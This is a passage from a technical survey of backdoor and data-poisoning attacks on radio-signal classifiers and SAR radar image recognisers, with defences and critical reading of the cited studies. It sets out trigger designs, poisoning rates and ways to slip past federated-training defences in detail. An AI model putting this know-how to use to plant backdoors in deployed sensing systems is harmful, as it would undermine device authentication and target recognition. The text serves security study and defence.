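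Tianya Zhao and colleagues do not report testing the LIME-guided trigger on a clean model. This trigger carries features of the target device, so it might fool a clean model too. The crude trigger, which puts large values in the first eight samples, carries no such features and is unlikely to push a clean model towards the first device in every dataset. Its high success is therefore good evidence that the networks learned a backdoor.

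Although the trigger was small, the attack could be noticed because it lowered clean accuracy on ORACLE by more than six percentage points for two of the three I/Q networks. Someone who had trained only on the poisoned data would have no clean model for comparison, but might notice if accuracy was lower than in published results.

The labels are more likely to reveal the attack. If WiSig's roughly 103,000 signals are spread evenly over its 130 devices, each device has about 790. Relabelling 10% of the dataset as one device gives that device about 11,000, or 14 times as many. A user who counted the signals per device would notice this immediately. The same poisoning rate is harder to notice in a dataset with fewer devices, such as ORACLE, where the target device would have about two and a half times its normal share.

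Converting the signals to spectrograms gave only limited protection. The attacker adds the trigger to the I/Q samples before the conversion, which cuts the signal into short slices and applies a Fourier transform to each. The attack's success rate fell by about four percentage points on ORACLE and on the merged data, stayed the same on CORES and rose slightly on WiSig. On LoRa, it fell for every trigger, although the LIME-guided one kept the highest rate. The LoRa classifiers were also less accurate to begin with, at 72.5% to 81.6% on clean data, and every attack lowered that accuracy further. A journal version, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks Against Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also tests the attack under domain shift, where the conditions in use differ from those in training.

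### Poisoning a model before the user has any data

The LIME-guided attack still needs labelled signals from the target device. Tianya Zhao, Wang and colleagues removed that requirement in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) by attacking a part of the model that the user downloads.

That part is an encoder, which turns each signal into a list of numbers called its representation. Developers train encoders on large amounts of unlabelled data, for example by hiding parts of a signal and having the network fill them in. The user then trains a small classifier to identify their own devices from these representations, which takes far fewer labelled signals than training a whole model.

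The attacker downloads a clean encoder F and retrains a copy F′ on unlabelled public signals from other devices. "Data-free" therefore means free of the user's data. The attacker also prepares eight triggers t₁ to t₈, each a burst of weak noise 48 samples long, and chooses a representation e for each one. In simplified notation, the retraining minimises

$$\sum_{x\in D_c}\lVert F'(x)-F(x)\rVert^2+\sum_{x\in D_p}\lVert F'(x+t_j)-e_j\rVert^2$$

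The first sum runs over the clean signals and keeps their representations unchanged, so a classifier built on F′ works normally. The second runs over the poisoned signals, 10% of the total, and moves every signal with trigger j to the same representation e_j, whichever device sent it. The user's classifier will then assign them all the same label.

The attacker cannot know which device each representation will be classified as, because the user has not yet trained the classifier. The attacker can only spread the eight representations out so that they are likely to be classified as different devices. Tianya Zhao and colleagues mostly use cosine waves of different frequencies, which are perpendicular when treated as vectors. An earlier design from language models, which used lists of 1s and −1s, caused about as many errors, but the errors usually covered fewer devices.

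They tested nine encoders, five on I/Q samples and four on spectrograms, with three Wi-Fi and two LoRa datasets. An attack counts as successful if the classifier assigns the signal to any wrong device, which is much easier to achieve than making it pick a chosen device. If a backdoor makes the classifier assign every triggered signal to the same device, the signals that really come from that device are still classified correctly. With ten equally common devices, even a perfect backdoor of this kind would therefore cause errors only 90% of the time. The table compares the results with this limit.

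| Dataset | Devices | Triggered signals assigned to a wrong device | Expected for a perfect backdoor | Different devices reached with eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE (Wi-Fi) | 16 | 90.8% to 93.8% | 93.8% | 2 to 8 |
| CORES (Wi-Fi) | 58 | 87.3% to 97.3% | 98.3% | 3 to 8 |
| WiSig (Wi-Fi) | 130 | 89.7% to 98.8% | 99.2% | 5 to 8 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 72.8% to 89.5% | 90% | 3 to 7 |
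| The group's own (LoRa) | 10 | 89.4% to 90.8% | 90% | 3 to 5 |

Many of the results are close to the limit, but random guessing would produce the same error rate, as Tianya Zhao and colleagues acknowledge for the ten-device datasets. The last column is better evidence of control. On WiSig, eight triggers reached at most eight of the 130 devices. If the devices reached are effectively random, an attacker who wanted to pass for a particular device would have about a 6% chance that one of the triggers led to it, and would have to try them on the working system to find out. The attack is therefore more useful for disrupting identification, or for passing as any authorised device, than for impersonating a chosen one.

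Unlike most of the radio experiments, this one includes a check on a clean encoder, where adding the triggers to signals lowered accuracy by between 0.02 and 5.75 percentage points. Nearly all the errors in the table are therefore either caused by the backdoor or ones that the classifier already made on clean signals. Errors on clean signals are common on some datasets. On ORACLE, the weakest classifier built on a backdoored encoder had 55.7% accuracy without any trigger. Backdooring the encoder usually lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and at most by about 5.5.

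The backdoor mostly survived further training. Tianya Zhao and colleagues retrained varying shares of the encoder's weights on the user's clean, labelled signals. Clean accuracy improved, and the error rate on triggered signals stayed high in most cases, though it dropped slightly for one encoder when they updated 60% of the weights. The backdoor held up better than the one in *BadNets*, which retraining weakened. *Unveiling the Threat*, the journal version, offers an explanation: clean signals barely activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so training on clean signals changes those neurons little. A more elaborate clean-up method worked better but still left error rates on triggered signals above 50% in 32 of 45 cases.

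Larger encoders also held more backdoors. As the attacker added triggers, the attack's success fell with an encoder of 0.6 million weights but stayed high with larger ones of up to 2.3 million. The journal version adds a test with five LoRa devices at three positions in an office. The attack worked at all three but was weakest at the position nearest the receiver, where the signal was clearest.

### Attackers who never see the training run

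Hiding the training process from an attacker does not protect a fingerprinting model. By poisoning data alone, Tianya Zhao and colleagues reached attack success rates of 97.1% to 99.5% on ORACLE's 16 radios, compared with just over 99% for the jointly optimised trigger, whose designers controlled all of the training. Not seeing the training reduced attack success only slightly, although the loss of clean accuracy on ORACLE was larger.

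Knowledge of the user's devices matters more, because it determines whether the attacker can choose which device to impersonate. An attacker who can relabel a tenth of the training data can make that choice. One who only supplies the encoder needs no access to the user's data, but has to accept whichever devices the triggers happen to imitate. Checking the labels would help the user against the first attacker but not the second.

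Both attackers also have to deliver the trigger. The tests added it to recordings of devices that the classifier already knew. An outsider's radio would add its own distortion f to the trigger, and the channel would alter it further, so these success rates do not show that an outsider could transmit a trigger and be accepted.

An outsider may be able to pass for a legitimate transmitter without a backdoor. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a classifier trained on untampered signals from four radios in a laboratory. When the time and place changed, it misidentified one radio as another particular radio 98.7% of the time. An attacker who replayed signals recorded about two metres from the receiver passed for a legitimate device 96% of the time, without choosing which one. The classifier's only possible outputs were the four legitimate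 radios, so it could not label a signal as coming from an unknown device.

Impersonating a chosen device is harder without a backdoor, but possible in simulation. In simulations by Xu, Li and colleagues, an accomplice with a second receiver told the attacker how closely a forged signal matched the target's. The forgeries succeeded more than 95% of the time in many conditions, but only 0.2% of the time in one simulated office with no direct path to the receiver. The accomplice also needed to know the victim's classifier and how it extracted fingerprints. A backdoor planted through training data doesn't require this knowledge, but the attacker must have access to that data before the model is trained.

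## What has been shown on radar images of vehicles and ships?

Backdoor experiments on radar images are newer and rarer than those on radio signals. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed attacks on radar image classifiers in *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*. They covered only evasion attacks and found no public work on backdoors. A few backdoor experiments have since used synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, with military vehicles and ships as the classes.

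### Speckle as cover for a trigger

A SAR moves its antenna past the scene and records the amplitude and phase of the echoes at many positions. To compute a pixel, a processor corrects the recorded echoes for the distance between the antenna and one small patch of ground, then adds them up. Echoes from that patch reinforce each other, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel.

The patch itself contains many reflectors, such as stones and blades of grass, and their echoes interfere. If echo k has amplitude a_k and phase φ_k, the pixel's brightness is

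$$x=\Big|\sum_k a_k e^{i\varphi_k}\Big|^2$$

At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, moving one reflector 7.5 millimetres further away lengthens the round trip by half a wavelength and reverses the sign of its echo. Two neighbouring patches of the same grass can therefore produce a bright pixel and a dark one, a graininess called speckle.

Processors often reduce speckle by averaging L independent images of the same ground, called looks. The brightness of uniform ground then follows a Gamma distribution, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, use to model speckle. The probability density of a brightness x above zero is

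$$p(x)=\frac{1}{x\,\Gamma(L)}\left(\frac{Lx}{\mu}\right)^{L}\exp\left(-\frac{Lx}{\mu}\right)$$

Here μ is the mean brightness and Γ is the Gamma function. The standard deviation is μ/√L, so it equals the mean for a single look and is 58% of the mean for three. Speckle multiplies the brightness, so bright surfaces fluctuate more than dark ones, whereas receiver noise adds about the same amount everywhere.

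Speckle could hide a trigger. Suppose an attacker makes a 3-by-3-pixel block 50% brighter than the uniform ground around it in a three-look image. If the speckle in neighbouring pixels is independent, about 1% of untouched blocks are at least that bright by chance. A 128-by-128-pixel image contains about 1,800 separate blocks of this size, so around 18 of them would look like the trigger. Speckle in real images is correlated between neighbouring pixels, which makes chance bright spots even more common.

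The same speckle makes the trigger harder for the classifier to recognise. But the classifier is trained on many images that contain the trigger and are labelled as the target class, whereas a person checking one image has only one example. A defender could gain a similar advantage by averaging many images of one class, provided the trigger always appears in the same place.

Hou and colleagues add that SAR images have most of their energy in low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes in brightness across the image. A trigger spread over those frequencies changes each pixel only slightly. Ordinary photographs also have most of their energy at low frequencies, so this way of hiding a trigger is not specific to radar.

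### The image collections

Most of this research uses MSTAR, a US Air Force collection of SAR images of military vehicles. Hou and colleagues use ten classes, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, with 2,814 training images and 2,503 test images. Poisoning 1% of a training set this size means altering only 28 images.

The ship collections are OpenSARShip, from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, and FUSAR-Ship, from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. FUSAR-Ship pairs its images with messages from AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity and position, so its labels depend partly on what the ships transmitted. Hou and colleagues took 200 training images for each of six ship types from OpenSARShip. Their 2,483 test images are much less balanced, with 811 container ships and only 121 fishing vessels, so a classifier could do badly on fishing vessels and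 still have good overall accuracy.

MSTAR is an easy test. Gao, Zhang and colleagues mention a network with only five convolutional layers that classifies more than 99% of its images correctly. Part of this accuracy seems to come from the ground around the vehicles. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), a paper on evasion attacks, used heat maps to show that a network's attention was focused more on the background than on the vehicle. If most images of one vehicle type come from the same place, the texture of the ground predicts the label, and a network will learn to use it.

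This bias resembles the natural backdoors that Khaddaj and colleagues found in photographs. It also complicates backdoor experiments, because a network that already relies on the background may easily learn a trigger placed there, and the result may not carry over to a classifier trained on vehicles in many landscapes.

### Blending a trigger into the low frequencies

Backdoor attacks on overhead photographs came before those on SAR images. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) write in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* that the first backdoor in satellite image analysis used a white square of 25 by 25 pixels, which anyone inspecting the images could see. Their method, WABA, hides a whole second picture in the image.

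WABA uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image into a coarse version and several layers of fine detail. The attacker mixes the coarse version of the original, A(x), with the coarse version of a trigger picture, A(q):

$$A'(x)=(1-\alpha)\,A(x)+\alpha\,A(q)$$

The attacker then rebuilds the image from this mixture and the original's fine detail. With the simplest wavelet and two levels of separation, the coarse version holds the average brightness of each 4-by-4-pixel block. If α is 0.1, a block that averages 100 in the original and 150 in the trigger picture ends up averaging 105. Every pixel in the block becomes brighter by 5, so the edges and textures within it don't change.

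This is a dirty-label attack. Dräger and colleagues gave each poisoned image the label of the next class in the list, as in one of the digit experiments in *BadNets*. They report high success rates on four benchmark datasets, for classifying whole scenes and for labelling every pixel. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) illustrates the pixel-labelling attack on satellite pictures of Zurich.

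These experiments used optical images, so they did not test WABA under speckle. Speckle would probably hide the blended picture well. In a three-look SAR image, speckle would typically shift the average of a 16-pixel block by about 14%, nearly three times the 5% change in the example. The classifier would have to combine weak evidence from many blocks to recognise the trigger. Whether it learned to would depend on how many poisoned images it saw.

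### Letting evolution choose the trigger

In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to design a trigger for SAR images. The search starts with candidates that each add Gaussian noise to a random selection of pixels. It combines and mutates them over many generations to find a trigger that has a high attack success rate and changes the image little. A constraint keeps the backdoored model's classification error close to that of a clean model.

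The search algorithm, a version of NSGA-II, favors triggers that no other candidate beats on both success rate and size of change, rather than merging the two aims into one score. Suppose trigger A succeeds 95% of the time with a change of size 1.0, trigger B succeeds 90% of the time with a change of 0.5, and trigger C succeeds 88% of the time with a change of 0.8. The algorithm discards C because B succeeds more often with a smaller change. It keeps both A and B, and the attacker can later choose between them.

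Measuring a candidate's success requires a model trained on it. A patent by several of the same researchers, Li, Weng and colleagues' *Backdoor attack design and evaluation system and method of SAR image DNN*, describes training a clean model on the poisoned images and then measuring accuracy, concealment and attack success. If every candidate needed its own training run, 50 candidates in each of 40 generations would take 2,000 runs. That is feasible with a dataset as small as MSTAR, but the attacker needs suitable SAR images and a surrogate model to train.

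Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship with six types of network. They report that it succeeded more often than five earlier backdoor attacks and changed the images less. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the search optimised these two measures.

They measure the size of the change by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L2 distance poorly predicts what an inspector would notice in a SAR image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing nine pixels by 0.5 gives an L2 distance of 1.5. Changing all 16,384 pixels of a 128-by-128 image by 0.012 gives about the same distance, although the nine pixels might stand out and the slight change to the whole image would not. The measure also ignores where the change is. Speckle easily hides a small change on a bright vehicle, but the same change could be easy to see in the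 dark radar shadow behind it.

Zeng and colleagues write that no earlier research had studied backdoor attacks on SAR image classifiers, but this was no longer true when the paper appeared in July 2026. Much the same group had already published a defence, *DACO-BD* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2024), and tested it against five types of backdoor attack on MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship. *DACO-BD* also uses an evolutionary search, in its case for combinations of image alterations that weaken a backdoor while preserving accuracy. Hou and colleagues' study of backdoors in shared SAR training dates from January 2026 and cites a 2025 article by F. Zeng and others on a backdoor attack against SAR target recognition. The reference list of *CMo-IABA* gives June 2025 as the date the MSTAR website was accessed, so the claim to be first may have become outdated during publication. The patent makes a narrower claim,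 that its method is the first to search automatically for such a trigger with several aims at once, and the earlier work does not contradict this.

### Poisoning a shared SAR classifier

Hou and colleagues study federated training with ten participants. In each of 200 rounds, a central server picks five participants. Each trains the current model on its own images for two passes and returns the weight changes, which the server combines. The server is honest and cannot see anyone's images, though it may hold a small set of public or synthetic ones.

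One to five of the participants are malicious, and none of them can see the others' data. Each attacker adds a trigger to 10–50% of its own images and relabels them as the target class. The trigger is a bright spot of 3 by 3 pixels, like the echo of a small strong reflector, inserted through the low frequencies of the image. Restricting a spot to low frequencies spreads it out and dims it. For example, if the coarse version of the image held only averages over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, a 3-by-3 spot within one block would become an 8-by-8 square with 14% of the original brightness.

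With one attacker among the ten participants, the attack succeeded 85.2% of the time on MSTAR when the server averaged the updates (FedAvg) and the participants held different mixes of vehicles. With three attackers, it succeeded 98.6% of the time. An average participant holds about 281 images, so at a local poisoning rate of 30%, a single attacker would alter about 84 images, or 3% of all the training data. The local rate for one attacker is therefore about ten times the equivalent rate in an experiment with a single training set.

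Hou and colleagues then compare ways of combining the updates. The table gives attack success rates for some of these methods when participants hold moderately different mixes of classes and the attackers poison either a single round or every round.

| Method | How it limits the attackers | MSTAR, one round | MSTAR, every round | OpenSARShip, one round | OpenSARShip, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
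| FedAvg | No protection | 95.6% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Krum | Keeps the update most similar to the others | 52.2% | 70.7% | 54.6% | 74.0% |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 46.5% | 65.1% | 49.3% | 68.3% |
| Lockdown | Restricts each participant to some of the weights | 16.2% | 26.5% | 18.0% | 29.1% |
| NADAFD | Hou and colleagues' own defence | 5.7% | 9.3% | 7.4% | 11.2% |

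Honest training in later rounds should weaken a backdoor, so the single-round results are surprisingly high. Hou and colleagues do not say which of the 200 rounds the attackers poisoned. If it was one of the last, the backdoor had little time to fade.

NADAFD combines three measures:

- The server applies a wavelet transform to each participant's update and flags the places where the participants differ most.
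- It produces training images with added Gamma-distributed speckle and a trigger pattern, guided by the flagged places. The participants train on these images with the correct labels.
- It scores how much each participant's updates and predictions change from one round to the next, and gives erratic participants less weight.

Removing the wavelet check weakened NADAFD the most. Against persistent attackers on MSTAR, it raised the attack success rate from 9.3% to 25.3%, compared with 16.4% without the special training images and 14.9% without the scores. Without the wavelet check, NADAFD was only about as good as Lockdown.

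The design of the training images raises a doubt about all these results. Hou and colleagues' formula for the images includes a trigger pattern T, the same symbol they use for the attacker's trigger, and they do not explain how an honest server would obtain it. If the server in the experiments had the real trigger, it could teach the model to ignore the trigger by showing it with correct labels. The low success rates would then overstate the protection against an unknown trigger. The scores also have a weakness, since an attacker can keep changes between rounds small by sending nearly the same poisoned update each time.

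Hou and colleagues also report different success rates after defence in different parts of their paper. They write that their chosen settings bring the rate below 3%, but their main results for the same kind of persistent attack show about 9% on MSTAR and 11% on OpenSARShip. Rates near 3% appear only with a single attacker or with 10% poisoning. Even 9% is well above ordinary error. A classifier with 95% accuracy that spread its mistakes evenly over nine wrong classes would send only about 0.6% of the images from other classes to the target class.

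When nobody attacks, the defence barely changes clean accuracy on MSTAR, which is 95.05% with NADAFD and 94.97% with plain averaging. An attack with three persistent attackers lowers it to 89.4% with plain averaging and 92.2% with NADAFD in one set of results, and to 83.5% and 88.4% in another set for what seems to be the same attack. In both sets, the drop is much larger than in most of the radio experiments, and participants who knew what accuracy to expect might notice it.

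Hou and colleagues argue that existing defences do worse on SAR images because they fail to distinguish speckle from attacks. Their experiments make this plausible. When they add stronger speckle to clean test images, NADAFD keeps the most accuracy. However, they don't measure how the amount of speckle affects trigger detection, so testing the explanation would require running the same trigger and defence at several levels of speckle. They also include FSBA in the comparison as a defence, although the article they cite for it presents a backdoor attack.

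### Finished images and real echoes

Zeng and colleagues put their triggers into finished images, as do Hou and colleagues. Hou and colleagues mention sensor spoofing as a possible way to compromise a participant, but do not simulate it in their experiments.

An object in the scene would have to produce the trigger through its echoes, and their effect on a pixel's brightness depends on their phase relative to the ground's echoes. If the object and the ground return echoes of equal amplitude, the sum can have any amplitude from zero to twice that of either one, so the same object could turn a pixel black or make it four times as bright as the ground alone. To produce a bright spot reliably, the object has to reflect much more strongly than the ground. The 2025 article by F. Zeng and others addresses this problem with triggers based on a model of how simple shapes scatter radar waves. In evasion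 research, *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) similarly considered scatterers placed around a target.

Evasion attacks still account for most of the literature on radar images. Gao, Zhang and colleagues list fourteen such attacks on SAR images, thirteen of them tested on MSTAR. They also list four on range profiles, three of which used the same three aircraft (a Yak-42, a Cessna and an An-26). In one of these, the attacker searched for the most vulnerable distances in the profile and added pulses there, as a jammer might, until the network classified an An-26 as a Cessna.

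No one seems to have since run a backdoor experiment on the range profiles of vehicles, ships or aircraft, or on their micro-Doppler signatures (the small frequency shifts that rotating or vibrating parts cause). The 2023 review also covers inverse SAR, which forms an image from the target's own motion, and found no backdoor work there either.

The evasion results affect how much a backdoor experiment on SAR can prove. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) shows that clean MSTAR classifiers can be fooled by patterns that, like Hou and colleagues' bright spot, imitate the echo of a real structure. Gao, Zhang and colleagues describe a universal pattern that fooled classifiers more than 60% of the time, even though the attacker had no access to the training images. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024)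 considers attackers who have only simulated images of their own vehicles.

Any wrong answer counts as a success in most of these attacks, but a bright spot might send some images to the target class even without poisoning. Hou and colleagues do not report how often their trigger does this to a clean model. Their success rates of 95% or more against plain averaging are probably mostly due to the backdoor, because the rates are averages over several pairs of source and target classes, and one fixed spot is unlikely to push a clean model towards all the targets. A few per cent of ordinary confusion between classes would matter much more for the rates that remain after defence.

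## Can training data be poisoned without changing any labels?

Most of the attacks described so far relabel the samples they alter, and the false labels can reveal the attack. A relabelled sample looks wrong to anyone who compares it with its label, and relabelling many samples enlarges the target class. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) also points out that human annotators or trusted pipelines often assign the labels, so an attacker who contributes data may be unable to choose them.

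Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily false labels can be detected. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images in the style of *BadNets* and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images. They then ranked the 50,000 images by that classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives an image's label a low probability. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned images, whereas 300 images picked at random would usually include none or one.

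Conventional algorithms can identify a signal's modulation from a list of I/Q samples, which few people could do. Huang, Liu and Wang mention higher-order statistics, which are averages of powers of the samples. The two points of BPSK modulation, +1 and −1, have an average fourth power of 1. The fourth powers of the eight 8PSK points alternate between 1 and −1, so they average 0. Rotating the constellation doesn't change the size of this average, so if the noise is low enough, a check based on it would recognise a rotated QAM16 signal as QAM16 and expose the false labels of the phase-rotation attack.

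### Why correct labels make the attack harder

The obvious clean-label attack adds a trigger to samples of the target class and keeps their correct labels. The model can recognise those samples without the trigger, so learning the trigger barely reduces the loss. In the earlier example, an attacker poisoned 500 of 10,000 samples, and their false labels produced about 96% of the total loss once the model had learned the intended task. If those 500 samples had correct labels, the model would already give the right answer for them with a probability of 99%. They would add no more to the loss than any other samples, so their share would be 5%.

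When Turner and colleagues tried this attack, it succeeded more than half the time for only one choice of target class, even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class.

### A regular pattern across one class

One way to poison training data without changing labels is to add a regular pattern to enough of the examples in the target class. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni and colleagues (2019) added a ramp to handwritten digits, so that brightness rose steadily across the image. For traffic signs, where they considered a ramp unsuitable, they used a sinusoid, which looks like faint stripes. The pattern's strength was 40 for the digits and 20 for the signs, or about 16% and 8% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255. At test time the attacker can use a stronger version of the same pattern, which makes the attack more effective without making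 the poisoned training images easier to spot.

Such an attack can require poisoning a very large share of the class. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022; not the group behind *CMo-IABA*) tested other simple triggers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacks passed 90% success when 70% of the target class carried the trigger. At that point, accuracy on clean images of that class had fallen from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. The drop makes sense because a network that sees the trigger on most examples of a class comes to rely on it and does worse without it. A defender who compared accuracy class by class would notice the drop.

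### Making the samples hard to recognise

Turner and colleagues instead make the poisoned samples difficult to classify, so that the trigger becomes the easiest clue to the label. They do this in two ways:

- They use a generative adversarial network, which produces realistic images from short lists of numbers. They find the lists that best reproduce an image of the target class and an image of another class, then generate a new image from a weighted average of the two lists. A person still sees the target class, but the image has some features of the other one.
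- They change an image slightly to maximise the loss of a separately trained model. This is an evasion attack, except that the result goes into the training set.

In both cases they then add the trigger and keep the correct label. Suppose the alteration lowers the model's probability for the right class from 99% to 10%. Each poisoned sample then adds 2.3 to the loss instead of 0.01, and the 500 poisoned samples in the example account for about 92% of the total. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the trigger nearly as strongly as it did with false labels.

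*HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a defence, reports tests of the version of the attack that uses generated images. With a quarter of the target class poisoned and no defence applied, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on small pictures of clothing and 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so a quarter of one class is 2.5% of the training set. The attacker also needs images from other classes, either to train the generative network or to train the model that the perturbations fool.

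### Moving a sample inside the model

A network turns each input into internal features before it chooses a class. If two inputs have nearly the same features, the last layer treats them alike, however different they look. Gao and colleagues describe early attacks that used this "feature collision" to make a model misclassify one input or a small set, and a later attack, the hidden trigger, that used it to create a backdoor.

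The attacker takes a sample x_t from the target class, a sample x_s from another class (the source class) and a trigger v. With F for the network's features, the attacker looks for a small change p that solves

$$\min_{p}\ \lVert F(x_t+p)-F(x_s+v)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |p_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

The attacker puts x_t + p in the training set with its correct label. The trigger v never appears there, so nobody can find it by looking through the data. The attacker adds v only later, to a new sample of the source class.

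A toy model with two features shows why this works. Suppose each signal is a list of 100 numbers of typical size 1. Features A and B are each a sum of the 100 numbers with a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, and the two patterns differ at half the positions. For simplicity, every BPSK signal has features (A, B) = (1, 0) and every 8PSK signal has (0, 0). The trigger adds 1 to B, so a triggered 8PSK signal has features (0, 1). The clean model classifies a signal as BPSK whenever A is above 0.5.

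To poison a BPSK signal, the attacker has to move its features (A, B) from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Changing a number by 0.02 at a position where the signs differ can lower A by 0.02 and raise B by 0.02, so changing the numbers at all 50 such positions is enough. No number changes by more than 2% of its typical size, but the model now receives the features of a triggered 8PSK signal with the label BPSK. The rule "A above 0.5" no longer fits the training data, but "A + B above 0.5" does. A new 8PSK signal with the trigger has features (0, 1), so the retrained model classifies it as BPSK.

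The attack can fail if ε, the limit on how much the attacker may change each number, is too small. With a limit of 0.01, the poisoned signal gets no closer than (0.5, 0.5). The model can then fit the data with the rule "A above 0.25", which ignores B, so the trigger has no effect.

Because features in a real network are not simple sums, attackers approximate the solution by gradient descent, clipping every value of p to the limit after each step. They also need the right feature extractor F. According to Zeng, Pan and colleagues, the original hidden-trigger paper tested only victims who retrained a feature extractor that the attacker already had. The attack works for only one source class at a time.

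### The hidden backdoor in radio signals

Huang, Liu and Wang applied the hidden trigger to modulation classification, with 8PSK as the source class and BPSK as the target. Their signals, each 128 I/Q samples long, came from a public dataset of eleven modulations. The trigger was a run of 40 random values placed at random in the signal. They changed BPSK signals by at most 0.0001 per value to bring their features close to those of triggered 8PSK signals. The altered signals kept the label BPSK, so this is a true clean-label attack. Huang, Liu and Wang argue that higher-order statistics would still identify them as BPSK.

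At each noise level, the training set held 100 poisoned BPSK signals, 150 clean ones and 250 clean 8PSK signals. The attacker poisoned 40% of the target class, or 20% of the whole set. In tests on 200 triggered signals, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time at every signal-to-noise ratio from −20 to 18 decibels. The error rate on clean signals was low above −5 decibels. Longer triggers worked better than short ones.

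In Huang, Liu and Wang's scenario, the attacker slips the poisoned signals into an open dataset that the receiver's owner later uses to retrain the receiver's pre-trained network, F, to separate the two modulations. The attacker needs no access to the receiver but must know F to compute the signals. The attack is plausible if the owner started from a public model. Huang, Liu and Wang do not test how well it works with a surrogate network, or on a classifier that chooses among all eleven modulations.

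The near-perfect success rate has other weaknesses. The paper gives the trigger's length but not its power, so a reader can't tell how conspicuous it would be on the air. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 decibels, a trigger no stronger than the signal would mostly disappear in the noise, even spread over 40 samples. Either the trigger was much stronger than the signal, or the classifier was already labeling many noisy 8PSK signals as BPSK. A strong burst of random values might also confuse a clean model, and with only two classes, every error counts as a success. The paper does not report testing the trigger on a clean model.

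Moving the poisoned signals also separates them from clean BPSK signals inside the network, which is why activation clustering can find them.

### A trigger in the wavelet domain

*Wavelet Domain Frequency Steganography Backdoor Attack for Misleading Automatic Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes another attack on modulation classifiers. The attack splits each signal into components using a wavelet transform, as WABA does with images, and singular value decomposition, which breaks an array of numbers into a weighted sum of simple patterns. It then inserts the trigger into these components. Because the components come from the signal itself, the trigger looks different in every signal, so a defender can't search for one repeated shape. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack was more effective and harder to notice than existing methods and evaded several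 advanced defences.

Salmi and Bogucka describe the wavelet attack by Zhang and colleagues as a clean-label attack. Zhang and colleagues' abstract explains how they embed the trigger but does not mention the labels, so the description relies on Salmi and Bogucka. Confirmation would be useful because *BAAT*, a paper on image classifiers, reports that attacks with a different trigger for each sample had little effect when they poisoned only correctly labelled samples of the target class. If the wavelet attack does leave the labels unchanged, it has overcome that problem.

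### Correct labels with a rewritten loss

Tang and colleagues present a clean-label version of their jointly optimised trigger and call it the first on radio signals, although Huang, Liu and Wang had published theirs a year earlier. As in the dirty-label version, the attacker runs the victim's training. Instead of relabelling the poisoned signals, the attacker changes the loss. For a signal x with correct label y and trigger δ, training now minimises

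$$\frac{1}{L\big(f_\theta(\Gamma(x,\delta)),\,y\big)}$$

This term is about 100 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 99% (L is about 0.01), but only about 0.2 when that probability is 1% (L is 4.6). Training therefore pushes the model to misclassify triggered signals.

The labels in the file stay correct, but the training procedure treats them as answers to avoid. An honest trainer with the same data would teach the model to classify triggered signals correctly, so the attack doesn't work for someone who can only contribute data. The formula also leaves out the target class, and Tang and colleagues do not explain why the model should assign triggered signals to that class rather than to any other wrong one.

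One attack uses an idea from Turner and colleagues. It adds a second, very small perturbation that pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability. This hides the signal's real features and leaves the trigger as the main clue.

The clean-label and dirty-label versions used the same data and networks, so their results can be compared directly. The clean-label version's average success was between 99.5% and 100% for both modulation and RF fingerprinting, about the same as with false labels. For modulation, poisoning 1.4% of the data was enough in either version. For fingerprinting, the clean-label version needed 4% and the dirty-label version 1.4%. The clean-label modulation trigger also needed seven to eight times as much energy. Since it alters a tenth of the samples in a signal, each altered sample moves by nearly the signal's whole typical amplitude, compared with about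 a third of it in the dirty-label version, which makes the clean-label trigger much easier to see.

### What correct labels cost

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate than attacks that change labels, and still succeed less often. Most of the results here agree, but *NARCISSUS* is an exception.

| Attack | Labels | Data | Share of training set poisoned | Attack success | What the attacker needs |
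|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple triggers, tested by Zeng, Pan and colleagues | Correct | CIFAR-10 | 7% | Above 90% | Target-class images |
| Generated images, tested in *HaS-Nets* | Correct | CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 93% | Images from several classes |
| *NARCISSUS* | Correct | CIFAR-10 | 0.05% | 97.4% | Target-class images and related public ones |
| *BadNets* trigger, tested by Zeng, Pan and colleagues | False | CIFAR-10 | 0.05% | 88.1% | Control of the labels |
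| Hidden trigger, Huang, Liu and Wang | Correct | Two modulations | 20% | Almost 100% | The receiver's pre-trained network |
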